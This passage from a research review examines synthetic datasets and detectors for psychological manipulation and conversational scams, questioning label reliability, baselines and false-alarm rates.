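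In one published example, a character in one parent dialogue claims to have made the other character and doesn't want them to leave. In the other parent dialogue, someone accuses a colleague of extortion before the colleague has asked for anything. The child dialogue moves the first situation into a workplace. One speaker asks what would become of them if the other left, the other calls this a guilt trip, and the first replies, "Maybe a little." Real manipulators rarely admit it so readily. A detector trained on such a dialogue could learn to rely on the words "guilt trip", which wouldn't help when the target hasn't noticed the manipulation. This is only one example, but polishing a dialogue until its label is clear could easily make the manipulation less subtle.

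Some kinds of dialogue are also hard to produce. When Gao and colleagues expanded their web-video collection, the generating model refused 257 of 3,257 requests for safety reasons, though it refused none for the film dialogues. They had plenty of other source dialogues to use, so the refusals hardly reduced the number of new ones. But the model probably refuses mostly the most abusive material, and the group acknowledges that EvoSA can't produce dialogues that are both toxic and manipulative.

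### Whether the children deserve their labels

Three trained evaluators checked 200 new examples and judged that 186, or 93 percent, had kept the label of the examples they were made from. Of the 14 that had not, 11 were meant to be harmless.

Harmless dialogues probably drift more because combining two of them can produce a manipulative one. Suppose that in one harmless dialogue a woman reminds her brother how she looked after him as a child, and in another a man asks a colleague to cover his Saturday shift. If the model has the woman bring up the childhood just before she asks for the favour, the result is a guilt trip. Combining two manipulative dialogues is less likely to produce a harmless one, since the model needs to preserve only one manipulative move.

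If the evaluators saw equal numbers of each kind, 11 percent of the new dialogues labelled harmless and 3 percent of those labelled manipulative had the wrong label. At that rate, about 80 of the 760 supposedly harmless dialogues made from film dialogues would be manipulative.

The evaluators also rated the new dialogues for fluency and coherence. In the study's first version, manipulative dialogues averaged 4.27 out of 5 and harmless ones 3.79. Because of this gap, a detector could learn to treat awkwardness as a sign that a dialogue is harmless.

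The 93 percent is probably too high an estimate of what unprompted readers would say. Before judging the child dialogue, the evaluators read both parents, knew their label and had to explain why it fit. The group had also recruited only people who matched at least 80 percent of MentalManip's labels on a trial set. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, asked readers with neither this preparation nor this screening to label 100 of the original film dialogues. All three of MentalManip's annotators had agreed on every one, yet the new labels matched the old ones in only 72 cases. The new readers saw manipulation in 31 of the 50 dialogues labelled manipulative and in 9 of the 50 labelled harmless.

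In a blind reading, the original labels were not confirmed for more than a quarter of the human-written dialogues. EvoSA's child dialogues would be unlikely to do better. The evaluators' result shows that a child usually resembles its parents in the relevant way, but it doesn't make the parents' labels more reliable.

### Three training tasks, hardest first

MentalMAD also changes how the detector learns. It uses distillation, in which a small model (the student) trains on text written by a large one (the teacher). For each dialogue, the teacher writes a correct explanation of the label, an incorrect explanation, and feedback on what is wrong with the incorrect one. The student then has three tasks:

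- Task 1: correct a wrong explanation.
- Task 2: give a verdict and explain it.
- Task 3: give only the verdict.

Gao and colleagues added the first task because explanations of harmless dialogues tend to be uninformative. The teacher can point to a backhanded compliment as evidence of manipulation, but for a harmless dialogue it mostly lists what is absent, such as threats or gaslighting. A mistaken argument that a harmless dialogue is manipulative gives the student something specific to refute.

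Training starts with all three tasks, then drops the first, and then the second. This is an anti-curriculum, which goes from hard to easy. The aim is for the student model to learn the reasoning early and finish by training only on the answer it will have to give in use.

### Better dialogues or just more training

Adding dialogues to a training set also increases the amount of training, so a detector's improvement after augmentation doesn't show that the content of the new dialogues helped. Gao and colleagues therefore compared EvoSA with two other ways of enlarging a training set to the same size. One duplicated the original dialogues. The other gave the language model two parent dialogues with the same label and asked for a new, natural dialogue with that label, without EvoSA's steps for selection, recombination, alteration and analysis.

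| Training data | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original dialogues | 59.1% | |
| Duplicated dialogues | 63.5% | +4.4 points |
| Simple rewriting | 64.3% | +0.8 points |
| EvoSA | 66.8% | +2.5 points |

Duplication alone, which adds no new text, produced more than half of EvoSA's 7.7-point gain. New dialogues might have contributed the remaining 3.3 points.

The test was also small. The 59.1 percent matches the score of Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, on LegalCon, so the comparison apparently used that dataset's 208 test dialogues. LegalCon, introduced in *CLAIM* (2025), contains transcripts of courtroom dialogues from real proceedings and staged courtroom television. On 208 dialogues, the difference between EvoSA and simple rewriting is about five correct answers, which could easily be chance. The steps that distinguish EvoSA may well help, but this comparison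 can't establish that.

The group also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the result on ReaMent, their collection of dialogues from web videos. The figures below come from the study's first version and are for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba.

| Version of the method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.899 | 0.653 |
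| Without EvoSA | 0.670 | 0.717 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Without Task 1 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.802 | 0.623 |
| Without Task 2 | 0.652 | 0.721 | 0.728 | 0.626 |
| Without Task 3 | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.848 | 0.642 |
| All tasks throughout | 0.661 | 0.740 | 0.721 | 0.637 |
| Easiest task first | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.639 | 0.615 |

EvoSA adds 4.3 points of accuracy here, mainly because the detector labels more dialogues as manipulative. The accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that about 63 percent of the test dialogues were manipulative. In a set of 1,000 dialogues with that mix, the complete method catches about 565 of the 628 manipulative ones and wrongly flags about 224 of the 372 harmless ones. Without EvoSA, it catches 493 and wrongly flags 195. EvoSA therefore helps the detector find 72 more manipulative dialogues but adds 29 false alarms. That is worthwhile when most dialogues are manipulative,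 but if only 1 percent were, there would be about 70 extra false alarms for each extra manipulative dialogue caught.

This experiment doesn't hold the amount of training data constant, so some of the gain may again come from extra training. Training on the tasks in order seems to matter as much as the new dialogues. The score drops by 5.2 points when all three tasks are taught throughout, and by 8.7 when training starts with the easiest.

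### What ReaMent can show about real conversations

People wrote or spoke all of MentalMAD's test dialogues, which come from film scripts, courtroom transcripts and web videos, so a detector can't score well on them by recognising the style of the model that wrote the extra training data. That makes the results more informative than ChatbotManip's, where the same models wrote the training and test conversations.

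Gao and colleagues drew ReaMent's 5,000 two-person English dialogues from a web-video dataset called YTD-18M and filtered them before labelling. The filter used key phrases and detectors trained with the group's own method. Some of the 14 key phrases in the paper, such as "you are too sensitive", suggest manipulation fairly strongly, while others, such as "I do not remember", turn up in all sorts of conversation. Because of the detectors, ReaMent probably contains little of the manipulation that they miss, which would make the recall of similar detectors look better than it is. The harmless dialogues probably include many that such detectors tend to flag, so their false-alarm rate would be higher on ReaMent than on ordinary conversation.

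The annotators' kappa was 0.52, somewhat lower than the 0.596 for the film dialogues. Web-video speech may be harder to judge because a few lines from the middle of a video give little idea of what the speakers want from each other. ReaMent's very short dialogues are also a problem for augmentation, since Gao and colleagues found that quality may fall when a parent dialogue is too short.

In the later version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat was 70.9 percent accurate on ReaMent's strict subset, where all the annotators agreed. About 70 percent of those dialogues are manipulative, so a program that always answered "yes" would do almost as well. Beating GPT-5 Chat's accuracy on this test therefore isn't strong evidence of a useful detector. GPT-5 Chat's mistakes may have been more evenly spread between manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues, in which case its macro F1 would be well above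 the 0.41 that always answering "yes" would get. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

In the first version, only the 3-billion-parameter student model clearly did better on ReaMent than always answering "yes", which would be right 63 percent of the time on that test set. MentalMAD raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 43.7 to 63.2 percent, about the same as that baseline. The half-billion-parameter model improved from 48.3 to 56.5 percent but stayed below it.

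Gao and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on one collection and tested it on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web videos | Web videos | 0.713 | 0.653 |
| Film | Web videos | 0.695 | 0.627 |
| Film | Film | 0.758 | 0.667 |
| Web videos | Film | 0.740 | 0.649 |

When tested on web videos, the detector trained on film is within two points of the accuracy of the one trained on web videos. This is the study's best evidence that training on scripted dialogue can help with less scripted speech, although the two collections share features that ordinary conversation wouldn't have. Both consist of short, mostly manipulative exchanges that were filtered using key phrases and a model.

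The detector trained on web videos was more accurate on film than on web videos. The group suggested that film dialogue is more dramatic but simpler, and that training on real conversation produces features that generalise better. The mix of labels in the two test sets explains the difference at least as well. Manipulative dialogues make up about 69 percent of the film test set and 63 percent of the web-video one, so any detector that often labels dialogues manipulative will look more accurate on film. Macro F1, which gives the two classes equal weight, is almost the same on both (0.649 and 0.653).

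ReaMent is closer to everyday life than a film script, but people in web videos usually know they will be watched, and some are performing. Nobody tested MentalMAD on private messages, a relationship over several months, or an unfiltered stream of conversation. The results support using augmentation when a developer has a few hundred or a few thousand labelled dialogues and wants to miss fewer cases. They don't show how often the detector would raise false alarms if it ran on someone's phone.

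### Marking lines instead of writing dialogues

A variant can stop matching its label only if a model rewrites the dialogue. Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*, left MentalManip's dialogues unchanged and added information about them. They wanted the detector to learn which lines contain manipulation, because a single label for a whole conversation doesn't identify those lines.

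The researchers numbered the turns in each conversation and asked a small reasoning model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, to list the manipulative ones. Its answers varied, so they asked ten times for each conversation and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, merge the results. In their example, a man presses a nervous woman by telling her she will love being with him and there is nothing to worry about. The merged list includes all three of his turns, but only four of the ten runs had given exactly that list. The researchers checked a sample by hand and considered the lists highly accurate, but gave no figure.

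In the first of two training phases, a Llama model learned to output the marked line numbers. In the second, the researchers froze what it had learned, replaced the part that produces text with a classifier, and trained it to give a yes or no. Both phases used low-rank adapters, which keep a large weight matrix W fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so that the output for an input x becomes Wx + ABx. If W is 3,000 by 3,000, it has 9 million weights, but A and B with an inner dimension of 8 have only 48,000 in total. The second phase added another pair, C and D, giving Wx + ABx + CDx, and trained only C, D and the classifier.

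On the strict version of MentalManip, MentalMAD's best detector, built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, was 82.6 percent accurate, compared with 76.8 percent for the Llama-2-13B that Wang and colleagues trained. On the majority version, its best detector, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, was 78.6 percent accurate, compared with 74.8 percent.

But Abdidizaji and colleagues changed the base model, the training procedure and the data at once. They didn't train the same Llama 3.2 model on the original labels alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the marked lines.

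They also reported gains of 33 and 43 percentage points over Llama-2-13B in naming techniques and vulnerabilities. Llama-2-13B had assigned far too many labels, and it got the whole set right in only 2.9 percent of dialogues for techniques and 0.8 percent for vulnerabilities. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that Wang and colleagues had also trained, is a fairer comparison. The new method improves modestly on RoBERTa's score for techniques, from 26.4 to 35.7 percent, and hardly at all on its score for vulnerabilities, from 44.5 to 44.6 percent.

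Marking the lines that a detector considers manipulative lets a user see why it raised an alarm and judge whether the alarm makes sense. In the researchers' demonstration, one speaker urges another not to go with a man they distrust and suggests filing a report. The trained model marks both lines as manipulative, with the explanation that they control the other person's choice, but they appear to be a friend's warning. The marking prompt may encourage this kind of mistake, because the model is told that manipulative lines are present and asked only to find them.

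### The same dialogues read aloud

Transcripts leave out tone of voice, which can turn a polite sentence into a threat. To study its effect, Chen and colleagues created SpeechMentalManip by converting MentalManip dialogues into speech, keeping the words and labels the same. They assigned each speaker one of six commercial synthetic voices, generated every turn separately, and joined the turns with 0.2 seconds of silence between them.

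They then gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts audio, four worked examples followed by the recordings. The model judged each recording five times, and they used the majority verdict.

| Original label | Recordings | Flagged as manipulative | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulative | 250 | 87 | 34.8% |
| Harmless | 90 | 16 | 82.2% |

Recall was therefore 0.348. GPT-4 Turbo, also given worked examples, had a recall of 0.79 on the film dialogues as text. Chen and colleagues concluded that manipulation is harder for models to detect in speech, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speech, because they never gave Qwen the same dialogues as text. They had also tried two other audio models, SALMONN and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rejected them for flagging too many harmless recordings. Because they chose the model least likely to flag a recording, they would have found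 low recall even if speech made no difference.

The techniques Qwen named suggest that the voices did affect its answers. Of the recordings it correctly flagged, it attributed 49 percent to intimidation and 30 percent to persuasion or seduction. Intimidation makes up only 14 percent of the techniques in the film dialogues' own labels. A stern or warm voice is easy to hear, but recognising a rationalisation or an evasive answer depends on the speaker's words.

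The human comparison is better controlled, because Chen and colleagues had people label the same 100 dialogues as text and as audio. The text labels matched the original labels for 72 dialogues and the audio labels for 56. Since half of the dialogues were originally labelled manipulative, random answers would match about 50 times. Listeners heard manipulation in 28 of the 50 manipulative dialogues and 22 of the 50 harmless ones, so they could barely tell the two kinds apart.

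The synthetic voices may be the cause. The system generated each turn separately, so the method had no way to make a reply sound hurt or threatening in response to earlier turns, and the speakers never interrupt each other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the voices may not convey manipulation well enough to influence a listener. The original labels also came from people who had only read the words, and the same words can mean something different when spoken. Recordings of the film performances would help separate these explanations, but the film corpus has no timestamps linking its lines to the soundtracks, and copyright prevents researchers from sharing clips of many of the films.

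## SE-VSim and COVA: simulating a scammer and a victim

In a scam, the two speakers want different things, and only the scammer knows this. Scams therefore suit the two-model method, in which one model plays the scammer and another model, or a second copy of the same one, plays the victim.

### Two sets of instructions and one transcript

The scammer model's instructions give it a false identity and a goal, such as obtaining bank details. The victim model's instructions describe a person and leave out the other side's goal. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, write the two sides' messages at turn i as

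Aᵢ = F(C, G) and Vᵢ = H(C, P).

C is the conversation so far, G is the attacker's goal and false role, and P is the victim's personality. A program passes the growing transcript between the attacker and the victim until one of them ends the conversation or they reach a turn limit.

Because the two models share only the transcript, the victim model has to react to what the scammer model wrote. The victim may ask for a callback number, which forces the scammer to make an excuse. Trust may build over several messages or collapse. Some scams also fail without the models being instructed to produce failures, unlike in ChatbotManip's published persuasion samples. Detectors need these examples too, because they should recognize a scam attempt even when it fails.

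Using a separate model for each speaker doesn't guarantee better dialogues. *SPASM* (2026) proves that writing both sides with one model is a special case of the two-model method, in which both speakers have identical instructions and settings. Two models therefore offer more control, but the paper notes that data quality needs its own test. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (2025) reports such a test for group conversations. Those generated turn by turn followed the prompt's constraints more reliably than those generated in one go, but a qualitative evaluation found the two methods about equally viable.

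Lochstampfor and Roy (2026) faced the same choice in *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* when they simulated fake kidnappings, in which a caller plays the voice of a supposed hostage. At first the scammer model also wrote the hostage's lines, and an automatic scan found faults in 67.1 percent of the conversations, mostly because the model wrote several people's lines in one turn. Giving the hostage a separate model reduced this to 46.7 percent. The scan looks for faults of form, such as stage directions and repetition, so the improvement is little evidence that the conversations resemble real calls.

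Simulated conversations can also be too uniform. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026) used two models to simulate medical consultations. Real dialogues averaged 34.3 turns and synthetic ones 42.5, but the real ones varied almost three times as much in length (standard deviations of 12.3 and 4.3). *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), which tried both methods on crisis counselling, concludes that synthetic dialogues miss the dynamics of human interaction.

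A simulated victim has no savings to lose and no relatives to call for advice. A short simulated conversation also lacks the time a real scam can take. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) put simulated victims in contact with real scammers, and describe one conversation that lasted 28 days. The scammer took five days to suggest moving to another messaging service, then brought up Bitcoin, and on day 12 pressed the victim to install a fraudulent trading app. A ten-turn simulation can include all of these steps, but not the days of small talk between them.

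### SE-VSim's ten victims

Kumarage and colleagues built SE-VSim to study social engineering, which means deceiving people into revealing confidential information. The simulated conversations take place on a professional network like LinkedIn. The attacker poses as an academic funder, a journalist or a recruiter, and tries to get personal identifiers, financial details or intellectual property such as patents. Each of the nine combinations of role and target has 100 malicious conversations and 50 harmless ones, 1,350 in total.

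Each victim is high or low in one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety). This makes ten victims, each of whom appears in ten malicious conversations per combination. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model that is now well out of date, generated both sides of each conversation for ten turns.

The harmless conversations keep the funder, journalist or recruiter but remove the intention to steal, which makes them the matched benign dialogues that ChatbotManip only partly provides. The match isn't perfect, because the malicious instructions also call for an aggressive and persistent attacker. A detector could learn to treat pushiness as the sign of a scam and miss a patient scammer.

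The labels "malicious" and "harmless" record what each conversation was meant to be, and nobody checked them against the finished text. Two human annotators did read all 900 malicious conversations and rated each attack as unsuccessful, partly successful (the victim revealed nothing sensitive but seemed to trust the attacker) or highly successful. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, served as a third annotator, and the three reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.796. This is well above the agreement in MentalManip, probably because readers can see whether a victim revealed sensitive information. The tactic labels are less reliable because GPT-4o-mini assigned them alone.

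Highly agreeable victims were often deceived, as were highly conscientious ones, especially when the attacker posed as a funder. Victims low in agreeableness seldom revealed information immediately, but the attacker often gained some of their trust. Kumarage and colleagues argue that these patterns resemble findings about people, and that conscientious people comply with requests that look official. But some of the human studies they cite associate falling for phishing with *low* conscientiousness.

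The victim's instructions offer a simpler explanation. They describe a highly conscientious person as someone who is always prepared and finishes important tasks promptly. If a funder needs some forms completed, a model playing that person will probably complete them. The result may therefore reflect how Mixtral acts out a description rather than how conscientious people behave.

The choice of model also strongly affects how often a simulated victim falls for a scam. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, gave eight models the same instructions for playing an ordinary person facing a scam. In English, the victim played by DeepSeek-R1 fell for 0.8 percent of the scams, and the one played by Qwen-Max fell for 16.5 percent. SE-VSim used only one victim model, so its findings about victims' traits might not hold for other models.

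Studies with human participants are better evidence of susceptibility than simulations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people chatted with either a human or a language model following the same romance-scam playbook, and 46 percent complied with the model's request. Participants also trusted the model more than the human operator. The settings differ too much to compare that percentage with Yuan's, but it is a reason not to be reassured by the low success rates in simulations.

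### How SE-OmniGuard uses a victim's personality

Kumarage and colleagues tested how well several detectors could identify malicious conversations. One was ConvoSentinel, a 2024 detection pipeline by some of the same researchers, with its original models replaced by newer ones. Their own detector, SE-OmniGuard, splits the task between four models. They list one of the underlying models as GPT-4o in the results table but as the smaller GPT-4o-mini in the text.

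| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.520 | 0.407 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.578 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4o, two worked examples | 0.668 | 0.517 |
| ConvoSentinel with GPT-4o | 0.680 | 0.640 |
| SE-OmniGuard | 0.813 | 0.815 |

The scores are consistent with a test on 300 attacks and 300 harmless conversations. In that case, GPT-4o without examples would have caught 47 attacks and raised no false alarms. It flagged so few conversations that its accuracy was only a little better than guessing. SE-OmniGuard would have caught about 246 attacks and wrongly flagged about 58 harmless conversations. Around 42 of those false alarms came from the 100 harmless conversations with funders, who presumably have good reasons to ask about someone's finances and unpublished work.

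SE-OmniGuard is by far the best detector when half of all conversations are attacks. If only 1 percent were attacks, it would catch about 820 of the 1,000 attacks in 100,000 conversations and raise about 19,000 false alarms, so only 4 percent of its flags would be correct. GPT-4o, given two examples, catches only about a third of attacks, but its false-alarm rate in the test was around 1 or 2 percent. At the same 1 percent attack rate, between 15 and 26 percent of its flags would be correct. Which detector is better depends on whether missed scams or needless warnings do more harm.

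SE-OmniGuard first analyzes a conversation with three copies of Llama 3 8B. One gets a description of the victim's personality and judges whether the other speaker is exploiting it. Another checks the conversation against a list of known tactics, and the third looks for requests for sensitive information. Each answers yes or no and gives a reason. GPT-4o-mini then uses their answers and the conversation itself to rate how malicious the conversation is, from 1 to 10.

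A recruiter might tell a highly agreeable person that the whole team is counting on their reply. The personality model can connect this appeal with the person's reluctance to let others down. For someone low in agreeableness, the same line might be an ordinary nudge. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' detector did far better when its input included what the customer had disclosed.

But in that study the disclosure was part of the conversation. SE-OmniGuard is given the correct trait separately, because the researchers chose it when they created the victim. A detector on someone's phone would have to use a questionnaire or infer personality from earlier messages, and it would sometimes be wrong. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge this and call the system a proof of concept. A stored profile of a user's weak points would also be useful to an attacker.

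Nobody tested SE-OmniGuard without the personality model, so it is unclear whether the traits help. The improvement could instead come from the list of tactics, the extra reasoning or a greater tendency to flag. Randomly swapping the personalities would have been an easy way to check.

Failed attacks were comparatively easy for the detectors to recognise, since an attacker who is failing tends to repeat the request openly. The detectors performed worst on partly successful attacks, where the attacker had gained trust but not yet obtained anything, so a warning could still prevent the loss.

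### COVA's pipeline and its labels

*A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, by Carl Lochstampfor and Ayan Roy (April 2026), presents their first dataset, COVA. It contains 3,201 conversations, about 400 for each of eight scams aimed at older people: the fake grandchild in trouble, virtual kidnapping, Medicare fraud, romance, government impersonation, investment, lottery and bank impersonation. Although smishing means phishing by text message, the conversations simulate phone calls.

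The pipeline generates the conversations, audits their labels and trains classifiers. The scammer's instructions specify a false identity, a level of urgency, a payment method and how much the caller already knows about the victim. Half the callers know nothing, 30 percent know something such as a name, and 20 percent know family details. The victims are between 65 and 85 and vary in trust, awareness of scams and ease with technology. Their instructions also contain a target outcome, which steers the conversation without fixing how it ends. This steering reduces the independence that separate models are supposed to provide.

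A set of rules then labelled the outcome of each conversation by matching keywords, but often got their meaning wrong. The rules labelled victims as complying when they said they didn't have their credit card with them, and as recognising the scam whenever they cautiously mentioned the word "scam". Lochstampfor and Roy wrote better rules, which handled negation and gave more weight to the final turns, and applied them to the whole dataset.

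| Result of the audit | Conversations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label confirmed | 1,290 | 40.3% |
| Label corrected | 1,594 | 49.8% |
| Low confidence, label left unchanged | 317 | 9.9% |

To check the corrections, the researchers read 28 conversations and agreed with the new label in more than 90 percent of them, or at least 26. The sample is so small that, if exactly 26 were right, the true share of correct labels could plausibly be between 77 and 98 percent. The 1,594 corrected labels might therefore include anywhere from about 30 mistakes to more than 350.

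The audit reached no conclusion on 317 conversations, which still carry labels from the original rules. Where it did reach one, it rejected 55 percent of the original labels. At that rate, about 175 of the 317 labels would be wrong, or 5 percent of the dataset. The error rate could easily be higher for these conversations because they are ambiguous. It would have been safer to leave them out, at least from the test set.

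### Predicting the ending of a scam

For the main test, Lochstampfor and Roy reduced the outcomes to three: the victim complied, engaged without fully committing, or rejected the scam. The best classifier, one of the simplest, combined TF-IDF with XGBoost. TF-IDF gives a word or two-word phrase more weight the more often it appears in a conversation and the fewer other conversations contain it. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, predicted the outcome from those weights and 28 other features.

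| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost with TF-IDF | 72.5% | 0.691 |
| Longformer | 69.8% | 0.667 |
| DistilBERT, reading only the end | 69.8% | 0.674 |
| XGBoost without TF-IDF | 56.5% | 0.534 |

Every conversation in COVA is a scam, so the classifiers never learned to tell a scam from a harmless call. They predicted how a scam ended, and would give a genuine call from a bank's fraud department one of the same three labels. They also read the whole conversation, including the ending, so the 72.5 percent doesn't measure whether they could warn a victim in time.

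Lochstampfor and Roy compare this accuracy with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Always answering "engaged without fully committing" would be a fairer baseline, because it would be right for 54 percent of the test conversations. XGBoost recognised 33 of the 53 conversations in which the victim complied and mistook most of the others for partial engagement. It classified about nine more conversations correctly than Longformer, out of 324.

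The labelling method may favour word counting. Rules that searched for particular phrases assigned or confirmed most of the labels, and a classifier that counts phrases could easily relearn those rules. "Hang up" and "be aware" were among its most useful phrases. A test on labels from human readers would show how much of the 72.5 percent comes from identifying the outcome.

COVA-X, the dataset in *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset*, increases the number of conversations to 10,985, and on this larger set Longformer beats XGBoost, 79.7 percent to 78.4. Lochstampfor and Roy take this as confirmation that Longformer had needed more data. The extra data is likely part of the reason, but they also changed the prompts, the victims and the labels, and they leave separating these effects to future work.

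They report that in their first attempt, a programming error stopped updated prompts from loading, and greetings meant for the fake-grandchild scam spread to all the others. In the new set, about 1,060 conversations about unrelated scams still open with someone greeting a grandparent. Victims who were supposed to be sceptical also often gave in during the fake kidnappings, so the higher success rate of those scams (33 percent, compared with 15 percent overall) may be due more to the model's failure to stay in character than to the power of fear.

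The share of labels needing correction fell from 49.8 to 3.9 percent, but a stricter audit flagged another 5,734 possible errors, which the researchers have not yet verified. The new design may also have given classifiers a shortcut. Two of the five victims in each scam, Carol and George, have instructions to reject the scam quickly or to see through it. If their names remain in the transcripts, a classifier could predict many rejections from the name alone.

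### Letting the scammer report its own success

Yuan and colleagues simulated 18,648 scams in English and Chinese, based on ten categories of fraud published by China's Ministry of Public Security. Each of the eight models played scammer and victim against every model, including itself, for at most ten turns. At the end, the scammer model reported whether the scam had succeeded, along with a reason and the victim's decisive line. Two people then checked each report against the conversation and overruled it where necessary. The final results, with breakdowns as the remainder, were:

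| Outcome | Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scam succeeded | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The victim recognised it | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| Neither within the turn limit | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| The conversation broke down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Human checking matters most here because success is so rare. The percentages work out to about 890 successful scams and 17,760 other conversations. If the scammer model had wrongly claimed success in 1 percent of the others, it would have added about 178 false successes, making one in six reported successes wrong. Yuan and colleagues don't say how often the annotators overruled the models, so the actual error rate is unknown. COVA's audit shows that automatic outcome labels can be badly wrong when nobody reads the conversations.

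Even a careful reader has to decide what counts as a successful scam. In the published example, the victim agrees to open an investment account and make a small deposit once everything is ready. The scammer model labels this a success, and the label is left unchanged. But the victim has only promised to pay, and many people make such promises to end a call. SE-VSim's middle category, for victims who trust the attacker but have not yet given anything away, fits this kind of case better than a yes-or-no label.

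Annotators can't fix every mistake, either, because the scammer model's report also ends the conversation. If the model reports success too early, the transcript stops before the victim has a chance to back out. A separate program or model could decide when to stop instead.

Models' safety rules caused most of the breakdowns. Yuan and colleagues had already excluded OpenAI's GPT models because they refused from the first turn to play a scammer. More generally, the scammers in synthetic data come from whichever models will play the part, so a detector trained on that data may learn the habits of a few permissive models.

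### Bot Wars and 179 hours of scam-baiting

*Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025) tested its simulation by comparing 3,200 synthetic phone scams with 338 transcripts of YouTube videos, 179 hours in total, in which people deliberately waste scammers' time. The simulated victims were also scam-baiters, instructed to keep the call going while revealing as little as possible. Four models played the baiter, and two, Mixtral and DeepSeek, played the scammer. Each pairing produced 100 conversations for each of four scams.

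GPT-4 rated how natural each message sounded on a scale from 1 to 3. The baiters scored between 2.84 and 3, and the scammers between 1.23 and 2.29. These ratings come from a model that was also one of the baiters. But some older adults who tried simulated frauds as training in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) also found that the language model lacked human warmth and wasn't a very sophisticated fraudster.

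GPT-4's baiters came closest to the human ones on message length. But the measure gives full marks to messages of up to 30 words, and the prompts told the models to stay within that limit, so the score partly reflects how well GPT-4 follows instructions.

Comparing the content is more informative. In fake social security calls, human baiters revealed an average of 2.2 pieces of personal information, presumably mostly invented, and GPT-4 revealed 2.4 when DeepSeek played the scammer. GPT-3.5 revealed none. Human scammers asked for financial information in 54 percent of the technical support calls, while scammers played by Mixtral did so in 91 to 100 percent, depending on the baiter. Synthetic scammers seem to make their requests sooner and more predictably than real ones.

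These figures probably come from small samples, because percentages such as 8.33 and 83.33 can't result from 100 conversations but do fit groups of 6 or 12. GPT-4 also did the counting. When Basta and colleagues checked it against human annotators, it was 100 percent accurate on personal information but only 78 percent accurate on tactics.

The recordings have limits as a benchmark. The scammers are real, but the victims are performers who know the call is a scam, so the recordings can't show whether a simulated victim responds like someone who believes the caller. Spokoyny and colleagues add that scam-baiting videos tend to show short scams, because scams that take weeks to build trust don't fit into a video. A simulation that closely matches all 179 hours could therefore still be a poor guide to romance or investment fraud.

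Basta and colleagues didn't train a detector on the conversations, and the version they released leaves out the scammers' side. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same university, is more useful for labelling. Before each message, the models choose one of ten named strategies, such as urgency or reassurance for the scammer and delay for the baiter, so every turn in all 300 conversations has an intended label. Nobody has checked how often readers would recognise the chosen strategy in the message, and the researchers leave tests against human scammers to future work.

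## Scam conversations built from real cases

Several groups have started from real scams and used language models to rewrite, multiply or supplement them, instead of instructing a model to play a scammer. Real cases contain details that a model might not produce from its general knowledge of scams, such as the excuse a fraudster gives for wanting gift cards. Researchers can also use them to test detectors on conversations that no model wrote.

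For *ScamGPT-J* (2024), Tan, See and Kok used a model to expand a small collection of scam chats, which they used again in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025). *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) describes EARS, a detector trained partly on synthetic versions of calls between a bank and its customers. For *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), Adnan, Manjunath and Khare built the test collection ConScamBench-278 from published scams and a few that ChatGPT wrote.

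| Project | Real material | What models wrote | Test on real conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScamGPT-J and ASR | Published scam messages and the researchers' own chats with scammers | Nearly all of the 902 conversations | 30 chats from volunteers |
| EARS | Fraud-investigation calls and victims' written reports | All 1,115 conversations | None |
| ConScamBench-278 | 110 published scams | 18 scams | 193 scams, but the detector had no training on synthetic ones |

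### Ninety conversations become 902

Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4 screenshots of scam messages from news articles and police advisories. They also wrote scenarios based on their own exchanges with scammers, which they had prolonged to see more of the scammers' methods. GPT-4 used this material to write 90 conversations about fake officials, jobs, romances and investments. The cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote ten variants of each, changing the names, tone and style but keeping the scam. The researchers corrected or discarded the poor ones, leaving 902 conversations.

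The link to real scams is therefore fairly loose. One model rewrote the real messages before another model varied them, and police advisories probably cover typical scams more often than unusual ones. The collection has at most about 90 plots, however many variants it includes.

The group used these conversations to tune GPT-J, an open model from 2021, to predict a scammer's next message. A user would see the prediction beside the message that arrives, and a close match would be a warning. They left GPT-J's weights unchanged and trained only a soft prompt, a short sequence of numbers that the model processes before the conversation.

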